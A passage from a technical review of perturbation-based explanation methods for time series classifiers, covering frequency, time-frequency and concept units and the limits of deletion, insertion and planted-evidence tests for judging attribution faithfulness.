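Suppose one class contains steady slow oscillations and the other steady fast ones. A classifier gives a slow series a probability of 0.99 for "slow". The series is divided into ten equal slices with the same number of cycles in each, and removed slices are replaced with a flat line. With every slice removed, the output is 0.5. If each slice adds the same amount to the raw class score, removing one lowers the output only from 0.99 to 0.984. The slices are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.049, a tenth of the difference between 0.99 and 0.5. The attribution map is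 therefore uniform, although the classifier is almost certain. A fast series classified with the same confidence would have the same map, so comparing the two maps wouldn't show what separates the classes.

Sampling error can make such a map look more informative than it is. A slice adds 0.113 when it is restored first and 0.006 when it is restored last, so with ten random orders each value has a standard error of about 0.012. One slice could easily get a value of 0.03 and another 0.07, and a reader might look for a special feature in the second.

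Deep networks can learn such classes easily, since the final averaging layer of ResNet and InceptionTime largely discards position anyway.

### The feature-space assumption

timeXplain's time slices rest on what Mujkanovic and colleagues call the feature-space assumption: the classifier bases its decision only on patterns in time. A classifier might instead use the spectrum, which records how strongly each frequency is present, or a statistic such as the variance. KernelSHAP still produces a time map for such a classifier, but its peaks may be artefacts.

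Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of a slice that contains a spike. Removing the spike weakens the frequencies it contributed to. If the classifier relies on one of those frequencies, its output changes and the explanation attributes the change to the slice, although the classifier does not detect spikes.

The replacement can also cause artefacts. If a flat line replaces one tenth of a steady oscillation, the amplitude at the original frequency falls by 10% and the energy there by 19%. The total energy of the series falls by only 10%. The other 9% of the original energy moves to frequencies that the original series did not contain, because the oscillation now stops and restarts. If a classifier uses those frequencies as evidence for another class, the gap itself will change its output.

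Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that users may need some knowledge of the model to choose suitable units. This weakens the main appeal of a model-agnostic method.

### An early test on deep classifiers

In *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), Schröder and Zamanian tested explanation methods on synthetic series built from sine waves. In four experiments, the class depended on whether a short shape was present. In the other six, it depended on a latent property, which is a hidden parameter of the process that generated the series. This was the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. They trained six deep classifiers, including LSTMs and convolutional networks, and explained them with LIME, KernelSHAP and two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

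The methods did not give interpretable maps when the class depended on a latent property. Low classifier accuracy cannot explain this result in general, because the plain convolutional network reached 96% accuracy on the frequency tasks and nearly 100% on the amplitude tasks, but only 62% on the tasks with a short shape. The phase results for the plain LSTM are less informative, because its 52% accuracy suggests it had learned almost nothing.

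*What about the Latent Space?* recommends comparing maps from several methods. If one segment stands out, the classifier probably relies on a local shape. If the maps are unreadable, it suggests using a counterfactual, a similar series that the classifier assigns to another class. In the amplitude and phase experiments, counterfactuals made the taller peak or the shift visible. But an unreadable map is only weak evidence of a latent property, because using too few masks can also produce one.

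Schröder and Zamanian considered integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and an attention mechanism the most promising candidates for further development. They did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, but both can be adapted by choosing different units, without changing the methods.

### Switching off frequencies

LIME and KernelSHAP only need a way to turn each mask into a series that the classifier accepts. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, describe a general way to do this with any reversible transform $F$. They wrap the classifier $f$ in a new function:

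$$f'(u) = f\big(F^{-1}(u)\big)$$

The explainer alters the components of the transformed series $u = F(x)$. The wrapper turns each altered version back into an ordinary series before querying the classifier, which needs no retraining. With the Fourier transform, for example, the components are oscillations that sum to the original series. In the example above, the steady oscillation becomes a single unit with an attribution of 0.49, and the slow and fast series now have different attribution maps.

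timeXplain had already proposed frequency units in 2020. It divides the series into time slices and the spectrum of each slice into frequency bands, so three slices and three bands give nine units. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, where Mujkanovic and colleagues expect more information. For each slice, the method makes a copy of the whole series and filters out the bands that the mask removes there. It then joins the matching parts of the copies with gradual cross-fades.

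A filter with a sharp cutoff can introduce unexpected artefacts, so Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend a gentler, more predictable one. The alternative is to replace the removed band with the same band from a background series. In one GunPoint example, they explained WEASEL, a non-neural classifier that uses frequency content. Low frequencies mattered during the draw and the later dip, and high frequencies mattered while the arm came down. They did not evaluate the frequency units systematically.

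*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler calculation than LIME or KernelSHAP. It switches off random sets of frequencies and scores each frequency by the average class output over the masks that keep it. In the paper's synthetic test, the class depends on which of four frequencies a series contains, among many irrelevant ones. The classifiers were fully accurate, and FreqRISE ranked the relevant frequencies highest every time. Two methods that use the network's internals, adapted to report frequencies, scored 99.1% on a network trained with little noise, but only 52.4% and 63.8% on one trained with more noise.

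The test counts only the frequencies present in a series as correct answers. However, a series with frequencies 5, 16 and 53 belongs to its class partly because frequency 32 is absent. FreqRISE cannot detect the importance of that absence, because switching off an absent frequency does not change the series. Flat replacements similarly cannot reveal that a classifier relies on flatness.

The best type of unit can differ between two tasks on the same recordings. Brüsch and colleagues trained one convolutional network to recognise spoken digits and another to recognise the speaker's gender. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each input and averaged the probability that the network still assigned to the true class, so lower scores are better.

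| Task | Time units | Frequency units | Time-frequency units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

This fits what is known about speech. Pitch helps distinguish male from female voices throughout a recording, whereas recognising a digit also depends on the order of its sounds. The comparison is only approximate because removing 10% of the time points and removing 10% of the frequencies are different interventions.

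### Time and frequency together

*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpectralX, which applies LIME and KernelSHAP to a grid of times and frequencies. A 16-point window moves along the series in steps of eight points, and a Fourier transform measures the frequencies at each position. Each unit is one frequency range at one window position. A 150-point series has roughly 180 of these units, compared with about ten if it is divided into 16-point slices.

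The benefit is clearest when timing and frequency matter together. In a synthetic dataset, one class has a slow oscillation at the start and a fast one at the end, and another has them in the opposite order. A time map highlights the same two stretches for both classes, while a time-frequency map can distinguish the two classes.

The advantage was less clear on nine UCR datasets. Chung and colleagues explained an LSTM, a ResNet and a transformer, and measured how much the class probability fell when they removed the highest-ranked unit. The average fall for KernelSHAP was 0.131 with time slices and 0.128 with time-frequency units, and for LIME it was 0.139 and 0.146. These differences are small compared with the variation between classifiers. Chung and colleagues point out that a time-frequency unit removes less of the signal than a whole slice, so a similar fall may indicate more precise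 evidence.

They also added noise and measured what share of the eight highest-ranked units stayed the same. For KernelSHAP, the share rose from 0.59 to 0.70 when they switched to time-frequency units. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because they added noise to the raw series in one case and to the strengths of the frequencies in the other.

A longer window separates similar frequencies better but blurs their timing more. On one ECG dataset, increasing the window from 64 to 128 points raised KernelSHAP's average fall from 0.059 to 0.150.

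Rezaei and Liu also propose units based on the difference between each value and the one before it. For recordings of movement or heartbeats, 0 is then a natural replacement because it means no change. However, rebuilding the series requires adding up the differences, so even a unit with a precise position can affect everything after it. For example, removing a step of height 2 lowers every later value by 2.

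They suggest choosing between transforms by how sparse the resulting map is, on the premise that a map with fewer important units is easier to understand. Sparsity alone is a poor guide to what the classifier uses, because one can always construct a transform that represents the whole series as one component. The resulting map would be as sparse as possible but uninformative.

### Means, trends and other concepts

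timeXplain can also use the mean and variance of the whole series as its only two units. To remove the mean, it shifts the series to a replacement mean, and to remove the variance, it rescales the series. Four masks are enough for an exact answer. These units are useless if every series has already been standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, because the replacements are then the same as the original values.

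Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, extend this idea to six concepts, which they combine as follows:

$$x = \text{trend} + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \times \big(\text{low} + \text{variance} \times \text{high}\big)$$

The trend is a fitted straight line, the bias is the average level of what remains, and the scale is the largest remaining deviation. "Low" and "high" are slow and rapid changes, and the variance describes how the strength of the rapid changes varies over time. Together, the components must reproduce the original series exactly, because otherwise the mask of all ones would not return the prediction being explained.

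C-SHAP switches off a concept by replacing it with the same concept from a training series. Six concepts give 64 masks, so an exact calculation with 100 background series takes 6,400 queries.

Jutte and colleagues tested C-SHAP on GRU networks that classify standing, walking, sitting and lying from a motion sensor above the knee. Bias and scale mattered most, which is plausible because the average level reflects the angle of the leg and walking produces the largest movements. In a second task, predicting the remaining life of a jet engine from a pressure signal, trend mattered most. KernelSHAP on single time points had spread the attribution for the same evidence thinly across the series.

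A high attribution for trend does not prove that the network measures a trend. Suppose a model uses only the last value of a rising series. Replacing the trend with a flatter one lowers that value, so C-SHAP attributes the prediction to trend. A time map would reveal the mistake because all the attribution would fall on the final slice, but time maps of frequency-based classifiers have the reverse artefact. For the jet engine, a widely spread time map and a high attribution for trend are therefore better evidence together than either is alone.

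The choice of concepts also affects the explanation. For one motion recording, Jutte and colleagues found that scale was the most important of their six concepts. When they divided the same recording into levels of detail with a wavelet transform, the coarsest level scored highest and the rapid oscillation scored low. They attribute this to how the wavelet transform divides the signal's amplitude among several components. They set C-SHAP's filter and window by visual inspection and have not tested whether users understand the explanations.

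Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio use events instead of whole-series properties in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (2024). They alter random segments, find the rises, falls, peaks and troughs in each altered series, and group similar events. A linear model then relates the number of events in each group to the classifier's output. The reader learns what kind of event mattered, such as a fall, as well as where it was.

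The methods need different choices from the user:

| Method | Units | Choices in advance |
|---|---|---|
| timeXplain, frequency | Frequency bands within time slices | Number of slices and bands, and a filter or background series |
| timeXplain, statistics | Mean and variance | Replacement values |
| SpectralX | Frequency ranges at each window position | Window length and step |
| FreqRISE | Frequencies, with or without time | Transform and size of the masked regions |
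| C-SHAP | Six concepts | Definitions, order, filter, window and background series |

If the classifier relies on a property outside the chosen set, the attribution method assigns that property's effect to whichever units happen to change it. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) avoids a fixed list by grouping similar patterns of activity inside the network. This requires access to the network's internals, so the method is not model-agnostic.

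### Patterns whose meaning depends on context

A pattern can also mean different things depending on its context. A spike in a heart recording might be a warning sign at rest but normal during exercise. Suppose a classifier gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.9 if a series has both the spike and a resting rhythm, and 0.1 otherwise. If the spike and the rhythm are the two units, each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

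Bumps A and B in the earlier example had the same values, although either bump alone was enough for that classifier. The attributions therefore do not show whether a classifier needs both units or just one. Removing one unit at a time does show this, because the output falls by 0.8 for the heart recording and stays the same for the bumps.

Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, use the whole series to decide which local patterns should become units. Like ShapeX, on which it builds, CoLaX first measures how well each learned shape $k$ fits at each time $t$. A second network encodes the whole series. It gives each shape a weight $w_k$ for that particular series, and compares the signal at each time with a small set of typical backgrounds to produce a context signal $c_t$. CoLaX then adjusts the original fit $A_{t,k}$:

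$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k} = w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the influence of the context signal. The remaining steps are the same as in ShapeX, but use the adjusted fit instead of the original. Context therefore affects which segments are chosen, but their Shapley values come only from the classifier's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoLaX on transformer classifiers. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is again a perfect match with the labelled time points. ShapeX was the strongest competing method on all five datasets.

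| Data | What determines the class | ShapeX | CoLaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC-E | Number of patterns, equal amplitude | 0.641 | 0.933 |
| MCC-H | Number of patterns, higher amplitude | 0.811 | 0.977 |
| MTC-E | Type of pattern, equal amplitude | 0.610 | 0.723 |
| MTC-H | Type of pattern, higher amplitude | 0.679 | 0.920 |
| ECG | Presence of atrial fibrillation | 0.723 | 0.741 |

On the four synthetic datasets, the mean score rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and the average relative improvement was 30%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the context-dependent weights with fixed ones and removed the context network, the mean fell to 0.64. This suggests adapting to each series accounts for much of the gain.

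The evidence from real data is weaker. On the ECGs, the gain was small, and ShapeX did better on two other scores. No method was consistently best across the UCR datasets. The synthetic classes also depend on the number or type of short patterns, not on a slow background such as rest or exercise, so they test the motivating example only indirectly.

CoLaX also attributes nothing to the context itself. It leaves everything outside the selected segments unchanged under every mask and gives it a score of 0. If the spike in the heart example were the only selected segment, it would get the full 0.8 and the resting rhythm would get nothing, although the classifier needs both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaX's learned shapes, like ShapeX's, may miss features that only the classifier relies on.

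## How an explanation is scored when the right answer is unknown

Nobody knows the true attribution for a trained network's prediction, so researchers score attributions indirectly. They try to measure *faithfulness*, meaning how well an attribution matches what the model responds to. Sarpong and Commey point out that several tests go by this name but measure different things. One checks only local accuracy, which KernelSHAP satisfies by construction even when its individual values are poor. Most other tests alter the input in order of attribution and track the output.

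### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the parts of a series in order of rank, highest first, and records the class output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) credits the paired curves to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). Both tests need replacement values for the removed parts. For images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of the training images and removes the pixels in 100 steps.

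The series with two bumps, A and B, and a flat stretch, C, shows how the two tests differ. If the ranking is A, B, C, the deletion test gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the straight lines joining these outputs is 0.50.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area | AUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| A, C, B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| C, A, B | 0.77 | 0.50 | −0.27 |

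The ranking A, C, B misses the second bump. It gets the best possible insertion score, because one bump is enough for the classifier, and the worst possible deletion score, because the other bump stays in place until the end. The *AUC difference* is the insertion area minus the deletion area. All three scores depend only on the order of the units, so LIME's attributions of 0.4 and 0.07 per bump score the same.

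Restoring the top three of ten units produces the same altered series as removing the bottom seven. The insertion area therefore equals the area under the curve for removing the lowest-ranked units first, provided both curves use the same replacement and cover all the units. The *degradation score*, common in time series studies, is the area between the lowest-first and highest-first removal curves. It equals the AUC difference when all units are removed.

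The highest-first curve alone can be misleading. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) recall early experiments in which an unsuitable replacement reduced a class probability from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever points they altered. Any ranking would then get an excellent deletion score, but the degradation score would stay near zero because the highest-first and lowest-first orders would lower the probability equally.

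### InterpretTime

The output may fall because the test removed evidence, or only because the altered series is off-manifold. An earlier remedy, ROAR, also removes the top-ranked points from the training data and trains a new network. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new network may use different evidence from the one being explained. Their own framework, InterpretTime, instead trains the network being explained on series with the same kind of noise that the test later inserts. During training, they replaced a random share of the points, up to 80%, with standard normal noise in blocks of one to seven points.

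They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM that reads the series in both directions, and a transformer on three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** six channels of 500 points, each with a slow sine wave. Two random channels also contain a 100-point burst of faster oscillation, and the class depends on whether the two burst frequencies add up to at least 60. Each of the other channels has an even chance of containing a distracting square wave.
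- **FordA:** univariate recordings from a car subsystem, with or without an anomaly.
- **ECG:** 6,877 recordings with or without right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder. Turbé and colleagues reduced each recording to one average heartbeat per lead.

The scores use the relative fall in the class output $S$ when noise turns the series $X$ into $\bar X$:

$$\tilde S(\bar X) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

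The test alters a growing share of the points with positive attributions, starting with the highest, and plots $\tilde S$ against the fraction of the whole series altered. The area under this curve is $AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}$. A larger area is better because $\tilde S$ measures how far the classifier's output falls. Methods differ in how many points they mark as positive, so the framework extends each curve horizontally to the right edge of the plot. This favours methods that cause a large fall with few points.

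The second score, $F1\tilde S$, also rewards a ranking whose lowest positive points can go without much effect:

$$F1\tilde S = \frac{AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}\,(1 - AUC\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})}{AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}} + (1 - AUC\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})}$$

The formula lacks the factor of 2 in the usual harmonic mean, so a perfect score is 0.5.

KernelSHAP had the lowest $AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}$ of the six methods in all nine combinations of network and data.

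| Network and data | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, synthetic | 0.291 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
| LSTM, FordA | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.181 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, synthetic | 0.335 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| Convolutional, ECG | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.407 |
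| Transformer, FordA | 0.272 | 0.650 | 0.248 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.150 | 0.619 | 0.156 |

In four cases KernelSHAP did worse than a random order. This contradicts the remark by Turbé and colleagues that altering the top-ranked points systematically caused a larger fall than altering random ones. On $F1\tilde S$, KernelSHAP came last in eight of the nine cases. Shapley value sampling had or tied for the best $AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}$ in every case except the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepLiftShap did better, with 0.465.

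KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, and both used the average value at each time step as the replacement, so the gap between them is not evidence against Shapley values. Sampling error is the more likely cause, since a synthetic series has 3,000 single-point units. Turbé and colleagues note that Shapley value sampling required the most computation of the methods they tested. The result is strong evidence against running KernelSHAP on single points, but weak evidence about running it on 30 segments.

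Turbé and colleagues also checked the sizes of the attributions. If the removed points hold 40% of the positive attribution, removing them should cause 40% of the fall that comes from removing all positive points. No method showed this proportionality, and they conclude that attributions work more as a ranking than as shares of the prediction. But exact Shapley values would also fail this check, for example when only bump A is removed.

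Training with noise protects the test but not the explainer, because the explainer's altered series contained averages instead of noise. Šimić and colleagues object that this training method requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. They also criticise the reliance on a single replacement.

In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) applied the same scores to 20 public datasets and the same three types of network. KernelSHAP came last on every dataset with every network. The larger sample makes the ranking more secure, but the study used the same software, methods and type of noise as the earlier one.

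### When the test resembles the explainer

If a deletion test removes parts of the signal in the same way as the explainer, it partly repeats the explainer's own measurement. Suppose a stretch of an ECG has no effect on the classifier's output, but replacing it with zeros lowers the output because flat lines in the training data came from loose electrodes. An explainer that uses zeros will rank the stretch highly. A deletion test that also uses zeros will give this ranking a good score, even though it is an artefact, because the output falls steeply when the stretch is removed. An explainer that inserts realistic signal would rank the stretch low and score worse.

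*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an image method that directly optimises the scores used to evaluate it, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A good score then mainly shows that the optimisation worked, which is why the paper evaluates with two different replacements.

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) found that the best attribution method depended on how they replaced points in the series. They explained small convolutional networks on three large UCR datasets with seven attribution methods. For each of 16 ways of replacing points, they altered more and more of the top-ranked points, up to about three quarters of the series, and counted how many predictions changed class. In the table below, Saliency is a gradient method, and Occlusion replaces short stretches one at a time and measures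 the fall in output.

| Data and replacement | Series | Saliency | Occlusion | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zeros at single points | 3,601 | 1,744 | 2,029 | 1,743 | 1,743 |
| FordA, abnormally low stretches | 3,601 | 2,088 | 1,639 | 1,804 | 2,049 |
| FordB, zero stretches | 3,636 | 3,425 | 1,557 | 2,558 | 3,472 |
| ElectricDevices, zeros at single points | 8,926 | 7,227 | 5,249 | 8,782 | 7,944 |
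| ElectricDevices, dataset maximum at single points | 8,926 | 8,627 | 5,606 | 8,884 | 8,906 |

Occlusion scored best on FordA when the test inserted zeros or averages, which fits the circularity argument. But it scored worst on FordB when the test inserted zeros at single points, so a method that resembles the test doesn't always score best.

KernelSHAP did very well in Schlegel and Keim's test and very badly in InterpretTime. InterpretTime gives a higher score when the classifier's output falls early, whereas Schlegel and Keim count any change in the predicted class, even one that requires altering most of the series. On FordB, the class typically changed only after they had altered many values, and by then the order in which they altered them hardly matters. They also explained the training series, which the networks had overfitted, and did not compare the results with a random order.

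They recommend using several replacements and reporting the results on *perturbation analysis cards*. Each card covers one combination of dataset, method and replacement. It shows how many predictions changed and how many did not, which classes changed into which, how many values had to be replaced to change a prediction, how far the altered series moved from the originals, and how the attributions were distributed.

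Another approach is to test the explanation on other models. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* replaces parts of the data in several ways and measures how much accuracy a committee of "referee" classifiers loses. This makes the result depend less on the quirks of one network. However, it tests whether the highlighted points are informative for classifiers in general, so a map that correctly exposes one network's shortcut could score badly.

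The shape of an attribution map can also affect its score. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 attribution methods to 90 convolutional ECG networks. Altering the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest left the networks with an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, compared with about 0.92 for GradCAM. SmoothGrad ranks individual points, while GradCAM produces smooth regions. Altering scattered points can damage every heartbeat in a recording, whereas altering the same number in a few blocks can leave whole beats intact. Some of the difference in AUROC may therefore come from where the altered points fall rather than how well each method found the evidence. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* raises a similar concern about language models and corrects its scores for the expected loss of information.

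### One class can supply the whole score

On FordA, every method except Occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions with each of the nine single-point replacements Schlegel and Keim used. That is almost exactly the size of one of the two classes. Altering enough points apparently pushed nearly all series into the same class, so the predictions for series already in that class could not change.

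The degradation score can depend on the mix of classes in the test data as well as on the quality of the attributions. Suppose a classifier distinguishes flat series from series with one bump and gives the correct class 0.9. Each series has ten slices, and the test flattens up to five of them. A perfect attribution for a bump series ranks the slice with the bump first. Removing the highest-ranked slices first lowers the output to 0.1, while removing the lowest-ranked first leaves it at 0.9, so the degradation score is 0.8. Flattening slices of a flat series changes nothing, so its score is 0 however good the attribution is. With perfect attributions, the average score is therefore 0.72 if 90% of the test series have a bump, but 0.08 if only 10% do.

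Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in ResNet and InceptionTime on four UCR datasets. They tested four gradient-based methods and occlusion on 300 series per class, altering up to half of each series in steps of 2%. Besides six named replacements, they tried constants from −2 to 2. They then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. For two classes it is

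$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\big|$$

where $\overline{DS}$ is the average degradation score and the other two terms are the averages for each class. If the classes are equally large, the result is simply the lower of the two class averages. The table gives the scores for occlusion on InceptionTime, with zeros as the test's replacement.

| Data | Average score | Adjusted for class |
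|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, one class therefore averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0, much as in the flat-and-bump example. ElectricDevices looks better, but its result averages the gaps over all pairs of its seven classes, which can hide large gaps between some pairs.

The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. Scores also varied with the constant used as a replacement. On FordB, the adjusted score for occlusion on InceptionTime was −0.08 with a constant of −1 and 0.04 with 0.5. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate particular values with particular classes. They recommend reporting scores by class and using replacements that push predictions towards different classes. The study did not include LIME or KernelSHAP,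 but the problem comes from the test, so it affects their scores too.

### Planting the evidence

If researchers generate the data themselves, they can place the evidence at a known position and check whether the attributions find it. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a Python package for this. It builds each series as

$$x = n + f$$

where $n$ is a background such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and $f$ is a class-specific shape that is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window for every series, and for multivariate data it can place different shapes in different channels. It then measures the overlap between the attributions and the window. One score is the fraction of the total attribution that falls inside the window. Another checks only whether the single highest value does.

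Planted evidence can also be used to check the deletion test itself. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses eight synthetic datasets, two for each of four shapes: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a trend. In one dataset of each pair, the shape is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0. In the other, it is twice as long, covering 60 of 150 points instead of 30. Baer and colleagues explained ResNet and InceptionTime with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They then compared degradation scores with the area under the precision-recall curve for the planted window, rescaled so that 0 means chance.

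The two measures disagreed. Maps for class 1 did better on the planted windows in seven of the eight datasets, while maps for class 0 did better on the degradation score in six. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that did well on one was hardly more likely to do well on the other.

But the reversal depended heavily on the network. For the trend shape with different heights, the degradation scores in the detailed results average 0.43 for class 0 and −0.04 for class 1 with ResNet. With InceptionTime they average 0.14 and 0.41, which agrees with the planted windows. The flat-and-bump example doesn't explain the ResNet result, since by its logic the class with the stronger signal should score better.

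A low overlap score doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, because the network may not use the whole planted shape. Šimić and colleagues argue that a method is not at fault if it marks only the part the network needs. A network could recognise a level shift, for example, from its two edges alone. Baer and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low scores on their level-shift data.

The network may also solve the task without the planted shape. *xaitimesynth* warns of shortcuts such as differences in overall signal statistics between classes, and standardising each series can create one. For example, the level shift of height 2 lasts 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The longer shift raises the series average more, so standardising pushes the points outside the window lower, to an average of about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. With around 100 such points per series,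 that difference is enough to separate most series without using the window. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on these data, and it was the one dataset where class 1 attributions scored close to chance. Nobody has checked whether the networks used the background level, but if they did, a faithful map would have to highlight background points, which the score counts as errors.

A network can reach high accuracy on synthetic data by using a difference between the classes other than the intended one. A direct check is to leave the planted shape out of new series, or swap it between backgrounds, and see whether the predictions change accordingly.

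### From an average to a single map

All these studies report averages over many series, but a user usually wants to know whether one map is right. Wei and colleagues ranked the points in a transformer's synthetic test series with DeepSHAP, a method that uses the network's internals, and altered the top 15%. The class output fell by 66% on average, but it fell almost completely in some series and barely moved in others, where the top-ranked points were scattered over the whole recording. A small fall can mean that the map is bad or that the series lies far from the boundary between classes.

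*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) draws the same distinction for forecasts. In 30 randomly chosen sales series, the attributions beat a random order on both deletion (p < 0.001) and insertion (p < 0.01). The paper treats this as evidence about the method across the population, because the advantage varied between series by about as much as its average size. If the advantages followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the mean, the attributions would do worse than a random order on about one series in six.

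A better average score can therefore justify choosing one method over another for a given network and type of data, especially if that method also scores better in each class and under several replacements. To check a single map, a user can run the deletion test on that series and compare the result with those from deleting parts in many random orders. If the output falls much faster than with random orders, the prediction depends on the highlighted parts, at least under that replacement. The test doesn't show which property of those parts the network uses, or whether another part of the series could have supported the same prediction.

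## What comparisons on deep classifiers have found

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) was an early test of whether explanation methods built for images and text also work on time series. SHAP gave robust results on every network. DeepLIFT, LRP and saliency maps, which all use a network's internals, did better on particular architectures. LIME came last, most likely because it treated every time point as a separate feature and so had too many coefficients to estimate. Later benchmarks mostly support that diagnosis, but not a general ranking of SHAP above LIME.

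### Single time points and large inputs

*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve attribution methods on a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The study used six datasets, explained 100 test series from each, and did not tune the methods to the data. One of its tests starts from a series of zeros and restores the original values in order of attribution. The score is the share of values that must be restored before 90% of the network's predictions match its original ones, so lower is better. Feature ablation, in the last column, replaces one value at a time.

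| Data | Values per series | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 140 | 8% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Anomaly | 150 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| FordA | 500 | 79% | 90% | 65% | 44% |
| CharacterTrajectories | 546 | 15% | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 945 | 13% | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| FaceDetection | 8,928 | 49% | 70% | 68% | 25% |

LIME and KernelSHAP did about as well as the alternatives on four datasets and badly on FordA and FaceDetection. Input size can't be the only reason, because both methods beat feature ablation on the UWave series, which are nearly twice as long as those in FordA. On FordA, even the best of the twelve methods needed a third of the values, so the evidence is probably spread over much of the recording. FaceDetection is a poor test because the network scored an F1 of only 0.60 on its two classes, which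 leaves little reliable evidence for any method to identify.

Mercier and colleagues also added slight noise to one series per dataset and measured how much each map changed. KernelSHAP scored between 0.89 and 1.09 on five of the six datasets, while feature ablation never exceeded 0.06. KernelSHAP's maps were also among the least similar to those of other methods. Much of this is probably sampling error, since KernelSHAP estimates all its coefficients from one random set of masks and feature ablation uses none.

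The same noise weakens a result that seems to favour KernelSHAP. When Mercier and colleagues retrained the network on shuffled labels, the correlation between old and new maps fell to between 0.05 and 0.2, and KernelSHAP's was among the lowest. They took this as evidence that the maps depend strongly on what the network has learned. But if two KernelSHAP runs on the same network would also disagree, a low correlation between two networks is very weak evidence of that dependence. The check needs a comparison with repeated runs on an unchanged network.

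*TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022), a second benchmark from the same year, covers more datasets and a stronger network. It compares LIME, four other existing methods and its own method, also called TimeREISE, on InceptionTime across 17 datasets. The TimeREISE method averages the network's output over random masks of many sizes and densities. In the deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better, LIME had the worst average, at 0.339. The other four existing methods ranged from 0.322 to 0.335, and TimeREISE scored 0.252.

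LIME's overall average obscures a difference between large and small inputs. LIME was the worst of the five existing methods on each of the four datasets with more than 1,000 values per series. On the other 13, it had the best average of the five, 0.285, with feature ablation next at 0.291. LIME used a fixed number of samples, so its running time barely grew with the length of the series, but on the largest inputs the same number of samples had to determine many times more coefficients. Mercier and colleagues designed TimeREISE, which is a reason for caution about its lead but hardly explains this pattern in LIME's scores.

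LIME's maps were also the least stable on InceptionTime. Under slight input noise, LIME scored 0.218, compared with 0.053 for TimeREISE and 0.064 for both feature ablation and occlusion. LIME can therefore pick out useful points on average even though its map for a single series changes noticeably from one run to the next.

Both benchmarks used single values as units, so, like InterpretTime's ranking, they say little about LIME or KernelSHAP with 20 or 30 segments.

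### The same method on different networks

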